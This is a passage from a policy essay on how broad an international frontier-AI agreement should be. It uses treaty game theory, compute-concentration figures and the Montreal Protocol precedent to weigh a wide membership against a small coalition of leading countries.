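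A country may also be less willing to follow rules it had no part in making. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, adds that standards contain the assumptions of the people who write them, while everyone else pays to adapt. India has stayed out of the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime partly because it did not help to draft it. But dozens of other countries that did not help to draft the treaty have joined, including Brazil in 2022. Governments often accept rules they did not write when membership is useful enough.

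A more practical argument is that companies and traders can move their activity to countries that a rule does not cover. American limits on selling advanced chips to China are an example. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI's middle estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's computing power by the end of 2025. Malaysia has no frontier AI company, but a chip agreement would be easier to evade without its help. This is a reason to include Malaysia and similar countries, though it does not show that every country is equally important.

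Poorer countries also know about harms that outsiders miss. The UN Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026) reports that diplomats and experts at a February 2026 meeting warned that systems trained in rich countries perform poorly elsewhere, and noted that only about 2 percent of AI research comes from Africa. A tester in California would be unlikely to notice if a program translated "antibiotics" as "insecticides" in Tigrinya. This is a strong reason to include Eritreans and Ethiopians in testing and incident reporting, but it matters much less for a limit on the size of training runs.

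### Where the computers are

Those who prefer an agreement among a small group of countries point to the concentration of computing power. Tanner and colleagues cite the Scientific Panel's July report, according to which about 75 percent of the computing power of the 500 largest AI supercomputers is in the United States and 15 percent is in China. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives the same shares for March 2025, so they are already old for this industry. Newer estimates measure slightly different things.

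| What is measured | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Where the largest AI supercomputers stood in March 2025 | about 75% | about 15% |
| Where AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up by October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Who owned AI compute at the end of 2025 | 71% for five American companies alone | just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips |

By any of these measures, two governments have power over most of the machines that can train a frontier model. Two governments can also agree on a text faster than 193 can, and each can more easily check whether the other is complying.

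The percentages are an imperfect measure of control. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* points out that customers elsewhere can rent many of these machines through cloud services, and that some belong to foreign owners. China's actual share depends heavily on smuggled chips, which Epoch AI left out of its estimate of ownership. The supply chain also depends on one Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI (2026). Taiwan is not a UN member, so even a treaty that all 193 members joined would leave out the island where most of the chips come from.

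### Does a wide agreement have to be a weak one?

In the 1990s the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes observed that states keep most of their treaty promises even though violators are rarely punished. They concluded that punishment matters less than shared norms and help for countries that struggle to comply. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom answered in 1996 that states keep their promises because most are easy to keep. They defined an agreement's depth as how much it changes what states would otherwise have done.

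Deeper agreements make cheating more tempting. If an AI agreement requires each company to publish a page about safety, nobody gains much by breaking it, so it needs no penalty. If it requires companies to stop training larger models, cheating could bring a lead worth billions of dollars, so the penalty would have to be large. Downs and his colleagues argued that governments avoid deep agreements because they do not want to take on the enforcement.

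In later work they applied the same reasoning to membership. In an invented example, ten equally important states are negotiating how many months companies must spend testing a new model before release. The most reluctant state would accept at most one month, the next two, and so on up to ten. If all ten must agree on a common rule, they get one month each, or ten months of testing in total. The three keenest could agree on eight months each, for a total of 24. Five states could agree on six months each, for a total of 30, which is the highest total for a group of any size.

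Several scholars have disputed how general the trade-off is. Michael Gilligan pointed out in 2004 that it depends on every member having to accept the same terms. If each of the ten states instead promised as many months as it could bear, the total would be 55 and no state would be left out. Treaties vary their terms in this way when they give poorer countries longer deadlines. The United States and China would find it harder to agree on different terms, because neither is likely to accept a tighter limit on frontier AI than its rival.

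In 2013, Thomas Bernauer and colleagues tested whether stricter treaties attract fewer members, using more than 200 environmental treaties. Treaties with more specific obligations did attract fewer members, but treaties with monitoring and enforcement did not. Offers of assistance raised membership substantially. Negotiators may therefore be able to include monitoring and enforcement and still attract members if they also offer assistance. However, the study did not measure what effect joining had.

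A weaker agreement can also do more good in total than a stricter one. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024), a review of economic models of climate agreements, cites the finding that "modesty may pay", because modest terms can attract enough extra members to make up for each member doing less. This works for greenhouse gases, since a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. It is less likely to work for frontier AI, because a hundred countries without frontier developers could sign a limit on training without affecting any frontier developer.

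In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, the economist Scott Barrett (1998) distinguishes the problem of getting states to join a treaty from that of getting them to comply with it. In his view, the Chayeses looked only at compliance, while Downs and his colleagues treated the two problems as one. Barrett explains that a norm may lead states to keep the treaties they have joined, but no norm obliges them to join. A treaty must therefore prevent free-riding, in which states benefit from other countries' restraint without restraining themselves. Barrett found that once a treaty can do this, compliance is the easier problem, because a state that quietly breaks the rules cannot hurt the others more than one that leaves.

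### Why the fourth state stays out

Barrett's reasoning can be illustrated with ten equal states, each of which can hold back from developing dangerous AI. A state that holds back loses 2.5 but gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 1. Holding back alone would leave a state 1.5 worse off, so no state does it without an agreement. If all ten held back, each would gain 10 and lose 2.5, leaving it 7.5 better off.

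| States holding back | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | Total for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.5 | 2 | 15 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 22.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4 | 30 |
| 10 | 7.5 | no outsiders | 75 |

Two states would not keep an agreement because each would lose 0.5, but three would because each would gain 0.5. If one of the three left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop restraining themselves too, and the state that left would end up with nothing. The threat to stop is believable because carrying it out would be in the remaining states' own interest.

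A fourth state has no such reason to join. It gets 3 by staying out, but would get only 1.5 by joining, because it would gain 4 and give up 2.5. The other six states stay out for the same reason. The seven outsiders benefit from the members' restraint and do much better than the members, so each state would rather be an outsider. On the scale that Sprinz and Helm proposed, this agreement scores 0.3, because it achieves 22.5 of a possible 75.

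Barrett also found that states cooperate most widely when they have least to gain from it. Suppose each state gives up 9.5 by holding back, instead of 2.5. If only nine states held back, each of them would lose overall, but if all ten did, each would gain 0.5. The agreement collapses if any state leaves, so all ten stay. But the world is only 5 better off, compared with the 75 it could have gained if each state gave up only 2.5. A treaty that every country has joined may therefore have made little difference.

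Harstad notes that real agreements are often much larger than such models predict, and describes one way membership could grow. When a country stays out, the others can sign a short-term agreement and wait for that country to join the next round. In the climate models, members of a short-term agreement invest less in clean technology, so the absent country gets less for free and has more reason to join. An AI group might similarly agree to a one-year limit while an important country is missing, and promise a ten-year limit once that country joins.

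Penalties are more direct. The fourth state gains 1.5 by staying out, so a penalty of more than 1.5 makes joining the better choice. The same is true for every later state, because each new member gives up 2.5 and gets back 1 from its own restraint. Payment would also work. The three members would gain 1 each if the fourth joined, or 3 between them, so they could jointly give it slightly more than 1.5 and still benefit. But each member would prefer the other two to provide the money.

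### How the Montreal Protocol brought everyone in

The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, used both methods. It began in 1987 with 24 countries, and every UN member later joined, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. Rich countries largely stopped using CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by 1995, and the rest of the world followed by 2010.

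Members agreed not to trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out, and later extended the ban to products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Countries that stayed out therefore lost suppliers and customers. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points out that the ban also stopped manufacturers from moving to a non-member country and selling back to members.

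A trade ban alone would have been harsh on countries that had barely begun to use refrigerators. China and India declined to join at first. Poorer countries got ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 members set up a fund, financed by rich countries, to cover the added cost of switching to substitutes. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. In Barrett's terms, the trade ban punished free-riders, and the fund compensated countries that would otherwise have lost by joining.

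The 1997 Kyoto Protocol on climate change had no trade penalty. Harstad notes that only 37 countries committed to cutting emissions and that Canada withdrew in 2011. The economist William Nordhaus later proposed a climate club whose members would give each other trade benefits unavailable to outsiders. *Earth stewardship* compares this idea to the ozone treaty.

Protecting the ozone layer was an easier problem than climate change, and probably than AI. Voters understood skin cancer, scientists agreed on the cause, and companies had substitutes to sell. Barrett adds that the benefits were so large compared with the costs that every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no other country did. The designers of an AI agreement would have to persuade the biggest producers to stop racing, which the designers of the Montreal Protocol did not have to do, and they would have no substitute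 to offer that gives a country the same power without the danger.

### When two states matter far more than the rest

Barrett's example assumes ten identical states, but countries' AI industries differ. In a modified version, only two of the ten, A and B, have frontier developers. Each one that holds back loses 2.5 and gives every state, including itself, a gain of 2. If both hold back, each gains 4 and loses 2.5, leaving it 1.5 better off. If one leaves the agreement, the other would lose 0.5 by continuing alone, so it stops too. A and B can therefore keep the agreement without help. The other eight states have no frontier development to restrain, so their signatures add nothing.

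Suppose a third state, C, invites companies to train models there that A and B forbid, and this destroys half the benefit of the agreement. A and B now each gain 2 but still lose 2.5, so the agreement collapses. It can't work without C, even though C has never built a frontier model. A pact between the two leaders could therefore fail because of a country with plenty of electricity and no reason to refuse the investment.

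Some countries are already candidates for C. In 2025, Epoch AI listed plans for a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, a 3-gigawatt site in South Korea and a 1-gigawatt site in India. Companies may never finish all of them, and the US government has some control over what happens at sites that depend on American chips. More countries will become candidates if developers need less computing power each year for the same result.

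So the necessary members depend on what an agreement is meant to do.

| Purpose of the agreement | Countries it could not do without |
|---|---|
| Limit the largest training runs | The United States, China, chip suppliers and hosts of large data centres |
| Test open-weight models before release | Every country with a developer capable of making a dangerous one |
| Warn others about escaped agents | Any two to begin with, and more useful with each new member |
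| Set safety standards for products on sale | A few large markets |
| Find failures in local languages and services | The countries where people speak and use them |

Unequal power would also make trade penalties much more effective against small countries than against the United States, as it would under the plan to certify countries' AI regulation. The EU could close its market to American models, but its own businesses would suffer. Penalties that members are reluctant to impose deter little, so an agreement without the United States or China would have to rely mostly on other pressures, as the landmine treaty has.

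### What poorer countries would want in return

Most countries outside the AI industry have little to give up, but their speeches suggest they would not sign just any agreement. Governments put capacity-building first when the UN consulted them, and the Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries behind the frontier will join a global regime only if they share in AI's benefits.

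Jahangir and Hendrix collected fairly specific requests in September 2026. Bangladesh wanted technology transfer, training and affordable access. The Democratic Republic of Congo supported a fund for capacity-building and linked AI infrastructure to its minerals, including cobalt. South Africa also mentioned minerals and wanted Africa to process more of them itself. These minerals give their owners some bargaining power, but cobalt goes mainly into batteries, so withholding it would hurt car makers sooner than AI laboratories.

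Some of these governments worry about safety rules themselves. Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima, said his country would not surrender its technological future "to paranoia". Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, took calls to slow frontier AI seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Dar's fear is reasonable, because if the leading countries stop where they are and forbid everyone else to catch up, they keep their lead for as long as the agreement lasts.

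Developing countries want different things from AI governance. India wants each nation to build its own models, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, objects to regulating AI in advance. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan (2026) stress how much these countries' abilities differ, and treat the small island states of the Pacific and the Caribbean as a separate type. A shared data centre might interest Kenya, but Tuvalu would probably benefit more from a reliable internet connection and two trained officials.

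The 1970 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar exchange. States without nuclear weapons gave up the right to build them in return for a promise of help with peaceful nuclear technology. An AI agreement could offer cloud computing, training and early warnings of attacks to members that accept its rules. This offer would be better evidence of good faith than a general promise to close the AI divide, because each government could check every year whether it had received the help.

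Such help can also spread the danger it is meant to contain. India, which never joined the nuclear treaty, made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Shipping thousands of advanced chips to new members would leave inspectors with more sites to monitor. Renting members time on remote computers would be safer, since the provider could monitor large jobs and cut off abuse, but the provider could also cut members off for any other reason. An independent body that decides on suspensions could reduce that risk, if the countries that own the computers agreed to obey it.

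The ozone fund is only a partial model for financing an AI agreement. Its managers could work out what it cost a factory to replace CFCs. Malawi has no frontier laboratory to give up, so joining an AI agreement would create no comparable cost to refund. Donors would instead pay it for tasks such as inspecting shipments, reporting incidents or refusing to host forbidden training. They could set a price for each task, which might be easier to defend to their taxpayers than an open-ended fund.

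### What it takes to be in the room

A ministry with one person working on AI can do little with an invitation alone. Camelli and de Mooij recommend regional consultations, written submissions, online participation and explicit targets for balance. Participants at the UN Foundation's meeting asked for predictable timetables and for meetings that officials could join from their capitals. These measures cost little compared with computing power, but they still need funding. Zambia said it abstained in the Assembly committee's November vote because funding had not been secured. UN climate talks have a trust fund that covers travel for delegates from poorer countries, and donors could set up one for AI well before the second Global Dialogue in May 2027.

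Delegates also need enough technical help to judge what others propose. If negotiators have to choose between limits of 10^26 and 10^27 operations for a training run, a diplomat who cannot tell which companies each limit would affect will probably vote with a neighbour or a donor. That vote would increase the number of supporters without reflecting the diplomat's own judgement of the proposal. Countries in a region could share a small team of engineers, since few need a full safety institute of their own.

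Testing a finished model takes far less computing power than training one, so hardware need not be a large obstacle to local testing. Access to the models may be harder to get. Anyone can download an open-weight model, but a tester in Nairobi who wants to examine an unreleased American model needs the company's permission. An agreement could require companies to give that permission, and developers would then have to address what local testers know before release.

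### Starting small and opening later

Downs and his colleagues proposed reconciling depth and breadth by having the keenest states set demanding terms first, then admit others as they become willing to meet them. New members then have to accept the existing rules, which would have had to be adapted to suit them in a large founding conference. The European Union grew roughly in this way. *A Dynamic Analysis of International Environmental Agreements under Partial Cooperation* (Colombo, Labrecciosa and Long, 2021) also finds that a group can start small and become large over time if its members cooperate only partially, each giving some weight to the others' interests but less than to its own.

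However, an agreement has to start with the right states. On 21 September 2026, Finland and Norway launched an appeal for testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and a possible international institution for frontier AI. Jahangir and Hendrix report that 22 leaders supported it, while The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) counts 21 countries and notes that neither the United States nor China is among them. The group is small and keen, in line with the theory, and could agree on strict rules for products sold in its own markets. But it could not carry out a slowdown, because most of the frontier developers are outside it.

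A group of leading AI countries could cause resentment among those left out. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) considers a smaller summit for such countries and notes that deciding who qualifies is not straightforward. Building it on the existing network of safety institutes would leave China feeling excluded, and the paper also supports including views from the Global South in the summits. A founding group could reduce this resentment by letting other countries observe its meetings and comment on drafts.

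Negotiators can also write a treaty so that it takes effect only once enough important countries have ratified it. The Montreal Protocol needed only 11 ratifications, but those countries had to account for two thirds of the world's use of the chemicals it controlled. An AI treaty could set a similar condition for computing power. On the March 2025 shares, all countries except China, including the United States, together had 85 percent, so any higher threshold would require both the United States and China to ratify. Epoch AI's newer estimate puts the same group at about 90 percent, so a threshold of 86 percent would let the treaty take effect without China. A government negotiating this clause should therefore name both countries in it.

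Smaller technical agreements do not need nearly every country to join. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) suggests coalitions that share computing power or write common standards for problems such as detecting deepfakes. Other countries could adopt those standards later. The paper also discusses Costa Rica's proposal for a minimum that countries could reach by 2027, including shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Chatham House accepts that these measures would not bind the United States or China. They would still let a company in Ghana or Peru test its product once and use the results in several markets.

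Brookings considers it premature to merge AI governance into one system. Letting countries try different rules makes sense for product standards, because a country that tries a bad rule mainly harms itself. But a government that tries having no limit on frontier training puts everyone else at risk.

Starting with a few countries can also produce rival groups that never merge. China's World AI Cooperation Organization is open to countries that the American-led group wants as partners, and the State Department has drafted a letter telling supporters of its AI statement that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* notes that the letter was undated and unsent. Kazakhstan belongs to both groups, and if the letter made it leave one, neither group would be closer to a common safety rule.

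The founders of an AI group should decide how other countries can join before they have a privileged position to protect. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members control exports of nuclear equipment, admits new members by consensus, so China and several others were able to block India's application in 2016. An AI group could instead publish its conditions at the start, admit any country that meets them according to an independent assessor, and give that country a vote on the next revision of the rules.
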